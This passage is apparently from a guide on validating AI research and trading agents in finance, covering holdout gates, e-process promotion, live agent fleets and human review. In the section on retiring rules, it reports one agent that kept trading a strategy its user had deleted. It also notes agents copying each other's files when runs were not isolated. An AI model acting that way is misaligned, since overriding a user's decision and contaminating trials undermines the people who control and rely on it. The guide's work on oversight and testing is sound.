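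The operator should run these tests with the gate attached, because the gate may matter more than the language model. In *Propose, Don't Judge*, Qu, Chen and Wang (2026) built an artificial market with known true and false factors. They had a fixed script, a simple learning algorithm and a language model propose factors to four gates. A strict gate, which scored each factor only on returns from after its submission, admitted no false factors. Three flawed gates, each modelled on a common practice, admitted between 0.26 and 0.85 false factors per submission, whichever system made the proposals. On real data, however, a good factor typically waited about 500 trading days for the strict gate to admit it.

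**Planted leaks.** Gencay's oracle shows that statistical tests can miss a leak, but its enormous Sharpe ratio would alert any reader. A realistic error makes a better test. Quantpedia's *Guardrails Make the Researcher* describes one that comes from stock splits. After a ten-for-one split, most databases divide all earlier prices by ten. A low adjusted price in 2005 may therefore reflect a later rise that led the company to split its stock. A backtest that bought low-priced stocks and shorted high-priced ones turned $1 into about $500 with adjusted prices, but lost nearly everything with the prices investors saw at the time.

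Deleting later data and recomputing the scores would not expose this leak, because the adjusted prices are already in the file. An operator can plant the leak to test whether any part of the system checks what a price field means.

Liu also ran the agents three times on each dataset. The three commercial agents reached the same verdict in all three runs for 70% to 85% of the datasets. An open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, did so for 45% of the noise datasets and 15% of those with a real predictor. Wording also affected the verdicts. On another group of datasets, Terra reported success in 34% of cases when told that predicting returns was very unlikely to work, and in 87% when told that earlier research had found a genuine signal.

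Agents can disagree without any of them making an error. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents test the same six hypotheses about trading in an S&P 500 fund. The agents' estimates of the change in trading volume differed widely, and 95% of the variation came from whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares, both of which are defensible. An operator can specify such choices in the campaign contract, or run the alternatives and report all the results.

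Agreement among agents can also be misleading. Written reviews by other AI agents hardly narrowed the differences between estimates, but the estimates moved much closer together after the agents read the five top-rated reports, largely because the agents imitated those reports. In trial runs without isolation, agents found and copied each other's files. Repeated runs therefore have to be isolated from each other, and the operator must count the trials from all of them when correcting for luck.

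An agent can be tested on published anomalies, which are patterns in returns that standard theory does not explain, because later studies have shown which of the well-known ones lasted. But the agent's language model has probably read those studies and may recall their results. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which had agents reanalyse published papers, acknowledges that it cannot tell recall from independent analysis. Removing names, rescaling the variables and including effects published after the model's training cutoff make recall harder.

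### Testing the agent in the mode in which it will run

An agent that tests other people's ideas well may choose poor ideas of its own. *AutoAlphaBench* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ranked nine models on how well they turned a supplied hypothesis into a factor, and ranked them again when they chose their own hypotheses. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from first place to last. Three quarters of its own ideas concerned liquidity, and 63 of its factors scored zero. The correlation between the two rankings was -0.22. This gives no support to choosing a self-directed agent by its results on assigned tasks, though nine models are too few to show that skill at one task hurts the other.

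The amount of reasoning a model uses can matter nearly as much as the choice of model. In *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), nine models researched Chinese stocks using data from 2022 and 2023. In each run, a model could backtest up to five candidate strategies before committing to one, which the benchmark then tested on 2024 data. More reasoning often did not help, but GPT-5.6 Terra's total score varied by 14 points with the amount it used. At their highest reasoning settings, the nine models' total scores spanned 19 points.

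Of the 38 combinations of model and setting, 13 made money in 2024 and only one beat the average stock, by 1.4 percentage points. Qian and colleagues also ran the models without feedback from backtests. Feedback raised the average score by 10.4 points in the research years but only 5.7 points in 2024, so part of what the models learned applied only to the years they had searched. One year is too short to show which model is best, but an operator can compare an agent's gains on search data with its gains on unused data in the same way.

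### An agent that replicated nine anomalies

Quantpedia's study is the most detailed public account of an agent's mistakes on known anomalies. People chose nine published papers on US stocks and set the test periods, costs and standards. The agent read each paper, wrote a specification, coded it and ran the backtests on data that included delisted companies.

The agent built the whole pipeline, its faithful replications did not exaggerate the published effects, and the leading results held up on a second backtesting engine. But it made errors that would have changed the conclusions.

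| Error | Check that catches it |
|---|---|
| Bought past winners, although the paper buys stocks that have fallen at least 50% behind the market | Comparison with definitions quoted word for word from the paper |
| Excluded stocks below $5, although the paper's limit is $0.50 | The same comparison |
| Scaled up low-risk stocks with almost unlimited borrowing | Review of the code against the specification |
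| Made no trades in the first year | Review of the trade log |
| Generated millions of orders, where about 20,000 were enough | Review of the trade log |
| Held a suspended stock whose faulty price gave the whole portfolio a 76% gain in one month | Screen for stale prices and illiquid stocks |

The most serious error produced the study's only apparent success, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.95 in the final test years. The original paper's strategy buys recent losers and shorts recent winners among stocks far below their highest price of the past year. The agent instead bought stocks near their high that had dipped, and shorted stocks far from their high that had jumped. It also weighted all stocks equally, while the paper weights them by company size. When rebuilt correctly, the strategy had a significantly negative return in the test years after adjustment for market movements.

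People found this error by comparing the strategy with the paper. A second engine running the same wrong specification would not catch such a mistake, and neither would a correction for luck. When an agent invents its own factors, there is no paper, so people have to compare the strategy with the written hypothesis instead.

None of the nine anomalies had a significantly positive return on this measure from 2023 to 2025. This is weak evidence that they no longer work, because over three years a strategy needs a true Sharpe ratio of about 1.2 to have a 50% chance of reaching t = 2. It is also weak evidence about the agent's judgement, because an agent that rejected everything would have reached the same conclusion. Vlad Rodeski, who wrote the study and builds such agents, proposes a harder test in which an agent without access to the known answers has to separate anomalies that replicate from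 those that don't.

### Judging someone else's claim

Investors often have to judge an agent from a paper or a vendor's presentation because they cannot test it. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) examined what such evidence usually contains, using 91 papers on trading with language models. Zhang, who also ran the campaign on QQQ options, fixed the list of papers, the ten items to record, the analysis and five predictions before coding any of the papers. Language models did the coding and had to support each entry with a quotation, which a program checked against the paper.

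Of the 91 papers, 75 contained a trading test:

- 51% deducted no trading costs, 40% used a flat rate, and 9% estimated costs from data.
- The median test lasted 12 months, and about a quarter of tests lasted six months or less.
- In 51 papers, the test period was not known to fall after the model's training cutoff. All but one of these lacked an effective control for what the model might remember.
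- 9% reported a result adjusted for the number of trials.
- Five papers combined trading costs, a control for look-ahead and a count of trials.

Zhang correctly predicted that the median test would last a year or less and that most papers at risk of look-ahead from training data would not address it. His other three predictions were wrong. In one of them, he expected fewer than 10% of papers to report how many strategies they had tried or to adjust for that number, but 40% did. However, of the 23 papers that reported a count without adjusting for it, 13 were counting repeated runs of one strategy with different random seeds. Without those 13, the share is 23%, still well above his prediction.

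He also expected higher Sharpe ratios in papers with shorter tests and in papers that ignored costs. Only 13 papers stated a usable Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, and just two of those ignored costs, so the audit could not detect either pattern. The audit therefore does not show that weak methods explain the high figures in this literature.

The percentages come from one hand-picked collection and may not hold for all research on the subject. A second coder checked only 18 papers and disagreed on about one in ten of the more subjective entries. Each quotation shows that the words are in the paper, but the coder may have misinterpreted them. Zhang sells research tools in this field, so he has an interest in the result, but he has published the entries, quotations and code for others to check.

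He proposes that every paper report six things. The table shows them for an invented vendor whose strategy trades its full value every day and earned 20% above the risk-free rate in a year, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.0.

| What to report | The vendor's answer | What a buyer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Test dates and number of assets | January to December 2025, 40 stocks | The t-statistic is only 2.0 |
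| Main model, its training cutoff, and whether the test comes later | Cutoff in August 2025 | The model may have read about eight of the twelve months |
| Cost assumptions, and the cost at which the result disappears | No costs deducted | About 8 basis points per dollar traded would remove the whole return |
| Number of strategies, prompts or settings tried | Five random seeds | The size of the search is still unknown |
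| A statistic corrected for that number | None | The best of about 25 worthless strategies would look equally good |
| Comparison with a benchmark or with similar portfolios chosen without skill | The S&P 500 | If all 40 stocks are technology companies, the index is the wrong comparison |

Together, these answers leave very little evidence for the strategy, though none of them proves it worthless. If the vendor won't reveal how many strategies it tried, the buyer can send the vendor several datasets, some with real returns and some with shuffled ones, and count the findings from each.

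## Deciding when a finding may be used with money

A wrong finding costs little until someone trades on it, so a finding should first pass through a series of stages, each testing it on evidence that was not used to select it.

| Stage | What happens | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The agent searches and revises | Which ideas fit the past |
| Validation | The evaluator tests a shortlist | Which of those also fit a later period |
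| Holdout | The evaluator tests the finalist once | Whether the result holds on data that nobody used to choose it |
| Forward test | The frozen rule runs on new returns, without money | Whether it works on returns that nobody could have known |
| Limited capital | The rule trades a small, capped amount | What trading really costs |

The first three stages take only computing time, because the data already exist. The other two take months or years.

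### Why a holdout works only once

A holdout is useful because nobody has based a choice on it. This stops being true as soon as someone reacts to a result from it. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studied this problem in machine-learning competitions, where a public leaderboard scores entrants' answers on hidden data.

They describe an attack that needs no skill. Suppose the hidden data are n yes-or-no labels. An entrant submits k sets of random answers, keeps the sets that scored above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each label. Each kept set matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final score exceeds the true accuracy by an amount that grows with √(k/n). By a rough calculation, 500 random submissions on 4,000 labels would produce a leaderboard score of about 58%, although the true accuracy is 50%.

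The same thing can happen with trading strategies, even if the agent receives no scores. Suppose it submits 100 worthless, unrelated strategies to a one-year holdout and learns only whether each made money. About 50 will have made money, with an average Sharpe ratio of 0.8. An equal mix of those 50 has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its Sharpe ratio on the holdout is about 5.6 because the strategies' fluctuations largely cancel out.

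Some methods allow limited reuse of test data. Blum and Hardt's leaderboard publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, which reveals much less than publishing every score. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that returns only the decision to promote or reject, and divides a fixed error budget among all the sequences of decisions that could have occurred. When an agent improved a forest-cover classifier, this method cut the share of false promotions from as much as 20.7% to 0%, with almost no loss in final performance.

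That method needs far more data than a market holdout contains. Sun and colleagues had 2,000 or 10,000 independent examples, while six months of daily returns provide about 125. The standard also gets stricter quickly. With eight candidates per round and a total error of 5%, the error allowed for one comparison falls from 1 in 640 in the first round to about 1 in 13 million in the 200th, even if no candidate has passed.

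Reusing test data often causes less overfitting than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt re-scored 1,785 submissions from a real competition and found little overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites studies in which gains on old machine-learning benchmarks mostly carried over to new test data, but the research agents in its own experiments overfit when they had access to validation data and were steered towards overfitting. These results are only mildly reassuring for finance, where samples are smaller and real effects are much weaker.

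Using the holdout only once is therefore the sensible default, although it is harsh. If a candidate fails because someone entered the wrong trading cost, operators can't retest it on the same data. They should measure costs beforehand, write down what they will do after a pass and after a failure, and leave the holdout closed when the result can't change their decision. Zhang left it closed for a group of chart-based trading rules that had all lost money in validation.

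### The QQQ rule in full

Zhang's Monday-and-Tuesday rule for QQQ options shows what a holdout can and cannot establish. The rule was to sell put credit spreads close to the current price when the premium exceeded 10% of the distance between the two strike prices. The last row of the table is a rough estimate based on the length of each window.

| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
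| Profit per trade after costs, as % of strike distance | 5.69 | 4.82 | 0.52 |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |
| Minimum number of trades | 40 | 15 | 15 |
| Sharpe ratio after costs | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |
| Typical error in the Sharpe ratio | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Zhang rejected the rule because it failed one gate, although it stayed profitable in the holdout both when he doubled the trading costs and when he removed its best day.

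A six-month result of 0.26 or lower would occur only about 2.5% of the time if the true Sharpe ratio were 3, and about 19% of the time if it were 1.5. The holdout is therefore strong evidence against the earlier figures, but it is consistent with a modest edge. These percentages probably understate the uncertainty, because selling insurance produces occasional large losses that may not occur in a short window.

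### Why every gate has to pass

A single score can hide a failure. The average of the QQQ rule's three Sharpe ratios is 2.2, which most investors would find excellent. Zhang instead requires a candidate to pass every gate at every stage. His main gates are:

- a positive average profit after normal costs
- a positive average profit after higher costs
- a positive lower bound on the average weekly result
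- enough trades, spread over enough weeks
- in validations that cover several years, no losing year.

To find the lower bound, the software resamples the record 2,000 times, drawing whole weeks at random with replacement, and computes the average profit each time. It uses whole weeks because the same shock often affects trades in the same week. In discovery, 95% of the averages must be above zero. Zhang also computes a score, but uses it only to rank candidates that have already passed.

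Strict gates also reject good strategies. If a real strategy had a 90% chance of passing each of nine independent gates, it would pass all nine only 39% of the time. The true figure is higher because the gates overlap, but each additional gate still rejects some real strategies.

Several gates can also miss the same flaw. Zhang's overnight S&P 500 trade bought call spreads, which gain when the index rises, and 56% of its validation profit came from the index rising. The trade passed every validation gate because the gates checked whether it made money and could not identify the source of the profit.

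To separate the two sources of profit, Zhang fits

profit per trade = a + b × index return over the same hours + error

where a is the profit left after removing the market's contribution. Suppose a rule earns 0.10% per trade and gains 0.8% for every 1% rise in the index. If the index rose by an average of 0.07% while the rule held its positions, the market supplied 0.8 × 0.07 = 0.056 percentage points, or 56% of the profit. For the overnight trade, the lower bound on the remainder was negative, so Zhang rejected it.

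This check also stopped a more convincing candidate. Selling put spreads on the S&P 500 fund SPY won on 95.2% of days before costs and passed the ordinary gates in both windows. The market accounted for only 13% to 30% of the profit. The remainder was positive, but the lower bound of that remainder was slightly below zero. Zhang had fixed the rule before running the test, so he did not promote the trade.

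The regression is only an approximation for options. A put spread becomes more sensitive to the index as prices fall, and a straight line captures only the average sensitivity.

### Gathering evidence from later returns

A forward test provides clean data, but people tend to check it every week and stop when the result looks good. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated a fair coin, applied an ordinary 5% test at five points as the data came in, and got a false positive 16.5% of the time. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), from the trading-systems group DXRG, reports a real example. One of its p-values went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277, so the conclusion depended on when someone looked.

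An e-process avoids this problem by measuring evidence as the money held by an imaginary bettor, who starts with one unit and bets each day that the strategy will make a profit. If the strategy has no edge, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the bettor ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. This holds however often anyone checks the results and however long the betting continues.

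Benhamou and colleagues built a promotion procedure on this idea, called Promote. It works as follows:

1. When the agent proposes a rule, the system freezes the code, the settings and the trading costs. It gives the rule a share of a testing budget that can never exceed 1 in total.
2. The rule's evidence starts at 1. After each later trading day, the system multiplies it by 1 + bet × score. The score is that day's return after costs, scaled to lie between -1 and 1.
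3. The system promotes the rule if its evidence reaches 1 / (0.05 × share).

Suppose rule A receives a quarter of the budget, so its boundary is 1 / (0.05 × 0.25) = 80. With a bet of 0.1, its first three days might look like this:

| Day | Score | Multiplier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | 1.05 | 1.050 |
| 2 | -0.3 | 0.97 | 1.019 |
| 3 | +0.2 | 1.02 | 1.039 |

The agent then proposes a variant, rule B, and gives it an eighth of the budget. B's boundary is 160, and its evidence starts at 1 whatever the backtest showed. If the agent abandons B, it doesn't get that eighth back. Proposing many near-copies therefore uses up the agent's budget, but the risk of a false promotion stays at or below 5% for the whole programme. The actual system averages five bet sizes fixed in advance, so nobody has to guess the best one.

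Benhamou and colleagues first tested Promote on 24 calendar rules, such as buying at the turn of the month. They created 3,000 artificial histories by randomly reversing the sign of each day's returns, which left no pattern to find. Repeated ordinary tests promoted at least one rule in 94.5% of the histories, compared with 0.0% for Promote. The comparison favors Promote, because trading costs made the worthless rules lose money on average.

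A second experiment removed this advantage and let an agent choose its own candidates. The agent watched 32 streams of random numbers and registered those with the best recent records, about ten in each run. Promote made a false promotion in 1.77% of 3,000 runs, compared with 93% for repeated ordinary tests. Without the shared budget, the same e-processes made a false promotion in 18.4% of runs.

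The agent in this experiment was a simple selection rule, but the guarantee also covers a language model, provided that the model has no information about the returns used to score its candidates. Live returns meet this condition, but a historical replay may not, because the model's training data could include that period.

### Is nine years too long to wait?

Benhamou and colleagues also planted a real effect in the data and measured how often Promote found it within 2,868 trading days, or about 11 years.

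| Planted gain per year, before costs | Share promoted | Median wait when promoted |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 0% | – |
| 9.6% | 7.7% | 2,568 days |
| 14.4% | 70.1% | 2,327 days |
| 19.2% | 99.3% | 1,743 days |
| 28.8% | 100% | 1,049 days |

In the middle case, Promote missed three in ten good rules and took a median of about nine years to promote the others. Repeated ordinary tests found the same effect after a median of 125 days, but they promoted a rule in almost every history with no effect.

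With the best possible bet size, the wait is roughly

years = 2 × ln(boundary) / (Sharpe ratio)²

A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about 6 years if it has the whole budget and 12 years if it shares the budget equally with 23 others. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 1.4 years, while doubling the Sharpe ratio cuts the wait by three quarters.

On real data from 2015 to 2026, Promote accepted none of the 24 rules. The highest evidence value for any rule was 1.93, and the boundary for acceptance was 480. Only two of the rules made any money on average, so this result does not show that the gate is too strict. Repeated ordinary tests accepted a rule for trading industry portfolios in January, and that rule lost 0.9% a year over the full period.

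A simpler alternative is for the operator to test each candidate once, at a fixed time (for example, after two years), and correct for the number of candidates. According to *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026), methods with a preset schedule can detect effects more often than those that allow continuous checking. Qu and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chinese stocks. They counted a factor as a false admission if its later predictive power fell below a preset minimum.

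| | E-process gate | One test after 500 days | Three flawed gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| False admissions, four families of factors | 11.7 | 16.4 | 86 to 196 |
| False admissions, nine families of factors | 9.8 | 41.4 | not in this comparison |
| Sharpe ratio of the portfolio after costs, four families | 0.40 to 0.49 | 0.59 to 0.65 | – |

The single test admitted more weak factors than the e-process but produced a better portfolio. The e-process measured how well each factor predicted the next day's returns, which favoured fast signals that were expensive to trade. It almost never admitted momentum, which paid only when held for a month or longer. An operator should therefore test returns after costs, over the period the strategy will hold its positions.

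A portfolio that admitted every factor after about six months also beat the e-process portfolio. This is a serious objection to strict gates, but the factors came from families that people had already selected, such as momentum and volatility. An agent that invents its own factors will probably propose many more worthless ones.

For most firms, a reasonable compromise is to require more evidence when more money is at risk. A candidate that passes its holdout can receive a small sum that the firm is prepared to lose, while a large allocation waits for the fixed appointment or the e-process.

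### Starting with a small amount

A small live position shows what trading costs are long before it shows whether the strategy has skill. Suppose the difference between the expected and actual price varies by about 5 basis points from trade to trade. After 100 trades, the average difference is accurate to about 0.5 basis points. If the strategy trades once a day, its annualized Sharpe ratio over those 100 days still has a typical error of 1.6. Unexpectedly high costs are therefore a good reason to stop, but good returns in the first quarter don't justify raising the limit.

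Benhamou and colleagues treat a promotion as a request for permission to trade, not as an order. Trading starts the next day at the earliest, so the return that completed the evidence for promotion never counts as profit. Before each trade, a separate check determines whether the data are current, whether the fund can borrow the shares, how far the order would move the price, and whether the portfolio already holds the same position under another name. This check can reduce or block a trade without changing the statistical record.

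The capital limits belong in the software that sends the orders, not in the agent's prompt.

### What happened in two live fleets

Barton and colleagues provide the largest public record of language-model agents trading in live markets. Their agents trade rather than research factors, so the results bear on what happens after promotion, not on research quality.

The first fleet had 3,505 accounts that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in early 2026. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) explains that users set limits and wrote instructions, but only the agents could choose ordinary trades. About 16% of the accounts ended with a profit. The test was difficult because fees were 2.3% per trade.

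The second fleet traded cryptocurrency futures from June to August 2026, with around 100 agents active at a time. Most traded at live prices in paper accounts of $10,000. By late July, the fleet had lost $217,000 at a standard fee, and would have lost $148,000 with no fees. Over four days in August, its agents made money on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human retail traders. That is a short period, and the human sample came from a leaderboard, which may favour successful traders.

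No group of agents in the second fleet had a reliably positive return, whatever its strategy or prompt. An agent's results in one period did not predict its results in the next (the rank correlation was 0.018). Raising the limits of last month's winners would have been no better than raising the limits of agents chosen at random.

The agents also ignored risk when they sized their positions. Their median leverage was 5 both in calm markets and in markets almost six times as volatile. Forced closures, in which the exchange ends a position to prevent further losses, rose from 0.7% of positions to 4.3%. Barton and colleagues tried making the agents state how far the price could move before a forced closure. Agents that did so had more forced closures, 5.8% against 1.2%, probably because those agents were taking larger risks.

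A mechanical rule worked better. In a replay of 6,400 positions, an automatic exit after a 2% loss or a 4% gain improved the average result per position by 0.39 percentage points, though the fleet remained unprofitable. The live version sometimes failed. During one 48-hour period, a software quota left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders. The system should open a position only if it can place the protective orders in the same step.

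These results have limited generality. One family of models, Qwen, made most of the decisions. The simulated accounts also had no slippage or financing costs, so real accounts would probably have done worse.

### Decay and demotion

Promotion reflects past returns, so a strategy that worked for five years can cross its boundary and then stop working while its accumulated evidence remains high. Benhamou and colleagues therefore let an authorisation expire. To renew it, the strategy must accumulate evidence again from 1, from later returns only, with a new share of the budget. In one of their schedules, the boundary for a strategy that began as one of 24 equal candidates is about 790 the first time, 3,200 the second and 7,100 the third.

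Statistical tests are slow to detect decay in a factor's predictive power. Qu and colleagues run a second e-process that bets against each factor in use and retires the factor when the bet succeeds. In simulations, it took a median of 204 to 322 trading days to react, depending on how the factor declined. On real data, it also wrongly retired some factors based on short-term price reversals when their predictive power dipped just below the minimum. Their predictive power later recovered to more than twice that level.

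Demoting a strategy after a bad year is faster but discards good strategies. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 loses money in about one year in six, and one with a ratio of 0.5 in almost one in three. A loss limit is still necessary to protect the fund, but hitting it doesn't prove that the strategy has stopped working. Operators can set different responses in advance:

| Event | Response |
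|---|---|
| Missing prices, or code that doesn't match its fingerprint | Stop at once, until someone records the cause and the repair |
| A loss or exposure limit | Reduce the position automatically, then review |
| Costs above the expected profit | Stop, and register the rule again with the measured costs |
| Statistical evidence of decay | Retire the rule |
| Expiry of the authorisation | Stop, unless new evidence supports renewal |

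After retiring a rule, the operator also has to check that the agent has stopped trading on it. In the second fleet of Barton and colleagues, a strategy that the user had deleted remained in one agent's memory. The agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under that strategy and still cited the text three weeks later.

### When other agents find the same signal

A sound strategy can also fail because too many others use it. Two firms that give the same language model similar data may get similar ideas. In Gencay's repeated searches with one model, all five winners came from the same family of strategies.

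Using several models helps less than it seems. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and fair value explained. The remaining choices were still correlated, and more so among more capable models. For N agents,

variance of the average choice = (1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

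where σ² is the variance of one agent's choices and ρ is the average correlation between agents. The second term stays the same however many agents take part. In this experiment it was about half the variance of a single model, so ten models were almost as risky together as a thousand. The sample of seven models is small, and the test measured trading decisions rather than research ideas.

Similar behaviour is not always harmful. Ross and colleagues found that agents with accurate information moved prices closer to fair value in simulated markets. When all the agents read the same false commentary, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

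Evidence from outside such simulations is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents followed the crowd less than people did, and another study in which models copied analysts' ratings. In Barton and colleagues' first fleet, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour, but those agents all used the same model and could choose from only 12 tokens.

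*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models how quickly crowding could erode a signal. In the model, widespread use of AI cuts a signal's half-life, the time it takes to lose half its strength, from 5–7 years to 18 months. Meng and Chen tested this with simulations rather than observed returns, so the 18-month figure is a scenario. If it is right, it would greatly change the case for waiting, because a signal would keep about 40% of its strength after a two-year forward test and less than 2% after nine years.

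Crowding also makes it harder to sell. Xia and colleagues warn that similar agents may trigger their automatic exits at the same time, which is a drawback of the mechanical rule that helped the second fleet. Suppose a fund holds $10 million of a stock, and only $2 million can be sold each day across all sellers without moving the price much. The fund needs five days to sell its holding. If four other funds hold the same amount and sell at the same time, all five need 25 days.

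A firm cannot see its competitors' positions, and *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that the firm's own validation will not reveal them. The firm can still look for signs that others are using the same idea. It can give several commercial models the same research task and count how often they propose the same factor. It can also compare the strategy's returns with those of published factors and of its other agents. If the idea is common, the firm should set the strategy's capital limit by how fast it could sell when others are selling too.

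## Placing human review where it can work

An agent that tests 300 candidates a night produces far more than people can read. At ten minutes each, reviewing one night's output takes 50 hours, a full working day for more than six people. At one minute each, it would take five hours, but few people can tell in a minute whether a formula uses only past data.

Software developers already struggle to review all the code that AI agents write. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer who saw a week's code changes grow from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. A firm therefore has to choose which decisions get a person's full attention.

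### Every step, chosen points or afterwards

A firm can require a person to approve every step, such as loading data or running a backtest, before the agent takes it. This can stop a harmful action before it happens, so it suits rare actions such as deleting records, but it works badly for routine ones. If each candidate needs five approvals, 300 candidates need 1,500, which take more than four hours at ten seconds each. Each step also looks harmless by itself. Someone who approves the sixtieth version of a formula sees one reasonable backtest and may not notice that the agent is tuning the formula.

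When an agent needs approval only at a few chosen points and runs freely between them, a person can spend an hour on a decision instead of ten seconds. *Agentic Workflows for Alpha Research*, a 2026 case study on Jonathan Kinlay's website, describes twelve weeks of research on currency trading with two such approval points. The researcher approved each hypothesis before an agent wrote any code, and decided at the end whether a surviving strategy deserved a month of paper trading. Of 38 hypotheses, 14 survived an AI critic, four also survived robustness tests, and the researcher accepted two.

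The researcher worked about 18 hours a week. A similar period a year earlier took 22 hours a week and produced 11 tested hypotheses and one accepted strategy. The time spent on each candidate at the final gate did not fall. One extra strategy is little evidence of better research, and the two periods involved different projects, but the design kept the number of final decisions small. Its weakness is that the reviewer can miss any fault that the material at the gate doesn't reveal.

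Monitoring after the fact can reveal patterns across many trials, such as a sudden rise in the pass rate or many near-copies, but it comes too late to prevent irreversible actions. An operator can discard and rerun a faulty backtest but cannot undo a look at the holdout data. Monitoring is therefore enough for most steps inside the loop, while the few decisions that are hard to undo should require human approval.

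### Six decisions for people

| Decision | What the reviewer must see | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Research contract | The complete file, measured trading costs and all earlier searches on the same data | A missing rule, a guessed cost or a holdout that someone has already used |
| New data or vocabulary | The date each value became available, the code of any new operation, and a test with later data deleted | Unknown release dates, or an addition meant to rescue a failed candidate |
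| Memory reset | The entries to remove, everything that depends on them, and a saved copy | No copy, or trials that would vanish from the count |
| Opening a holdout | The frozen rule, its validation results, the trial count, and written plans for a pass and a failure | A rule that can still change, or a result that would not affect the decision |
| Promotion | The hypothesis, the code, every gate result and an independent rebuild | An unanswered serious objection, or a rebuild that gives a different result |
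| Capital | Measured trading costs, loss limits, overlap with existing positions and the time needed to sell | Limits that exist only in a prompt, or nobody available to stop trading |

Errors in the contract or the vocabulary affect every later trial, so an hour spent reviewing either one protects more work than an hour spent reviewing a finished factor. A memory reset is the easiest of the six to overlook because it looks like routine maintenance, but an operator who clears the memory whenever results disappoint and keeps the best run is selecting among searches.

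The independent rebuild gives the reviewer something to compare the finding with. In the currency project, a separate agent received only the hypothesis and a frozen description of the data, and rebuilt the signal from scratch. The rebuilt signal's information ratio had to come within 15% of the original's. A rebuild by a person would be more independent, but could take days.

### How well people check AI output

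The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. A reviewer with this bias may accept a wrong answer, or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

The closest experiment to financial research is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 2,784 people to check carbon dioxide emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports, and controlled which figures were wrong. Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error, and this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

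Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic factors. Sceptical participants caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes a week before the task but could not assign them at random, so we don't know whether making reviewers more sceptical would improve their performance.

The participants were online workers with no stake in the reports, so professionals may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without such evidence all tested experts on realistic tasks, and the bias was much weaker in the other studies that tested experts this way. But experts can still be misled. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which faulty computer advice made wrong clinical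 judgements 26% more likely.

None of these experiments tested people who approve trading strategies, but the finding about extra work suggests a change to approval forms. Many forms require a written explanation for a refusal but only a click for an approval. An operator can reverse these requirements. In the currency project, the researcher had to resolve every severe objection from the critic and could set aside a lesser one only by explaining why in writing. The form should still be pleasant to use, because a tired reviewer may start approving strategies without checking them carefully.

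### Fluent reasons and filtered results

A research agent can supply a well-written reason for every finding, which may make review worse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations increased people's reliance on AI, except when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. An economic rationale is usually hard to check, because a language model can write a plausible one for almost any formula. A reviewer can much more easily check whether a score uses the past 20 days of volume and excludes today.

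Reviewers can also miss problems in code that looks reasonable. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 51% of developers found such problems hard to spot, and 55% had difficulty with large changes. Most (63%) compared the code with its requirements, while only 38% relied on automated tests.

One remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation, which reduced over-reliance in research that *Trusting the Tool* cites. A reviewer can read the hypothesis and the code, then write down which way the factor should work and what would make it fail before opening the results. The currency researcher used a version of this rule, writing a paragraph on why the mechanism was plausible before looking at the final score.

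Filtering can also mislead reviewers. A reviewer who receives only the three results that survive a week of searching may assume that earlier checks removed the errors, but the remaining errors are the ones those checks cannot detect. A study of clinicians offers a partial parallel. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that selective prediction, where a system withholds its answer when it is unsure, reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives. A reviewer could likewise miss a fault because an AI critic raised no objection.

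Operators can test whether the rationales given to the reviewer contain any information. They can pair each accepted factor with a rejected one, remove the scores, and ask the reviewer which one passed. A reviewer who guesses will get 15 or more of 20 pairs right about 2% of the time. If the reviewer does no better than chance, the rationales should not count in the decision. A good result is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may remember which kinds of stock did well in the years tested.

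### Using an AI critic as a reviewer

An AI critic can read all 300 candidates overnight. In the currency project, separate calls to language models proposed hypotheses, wrote code, criticised the result and ran further tests. The critic could report faults but not repair them. Each call started with a fresh context and passed on only a structured record, so the critic never saw the conversation in which another agent had argued for an idea.

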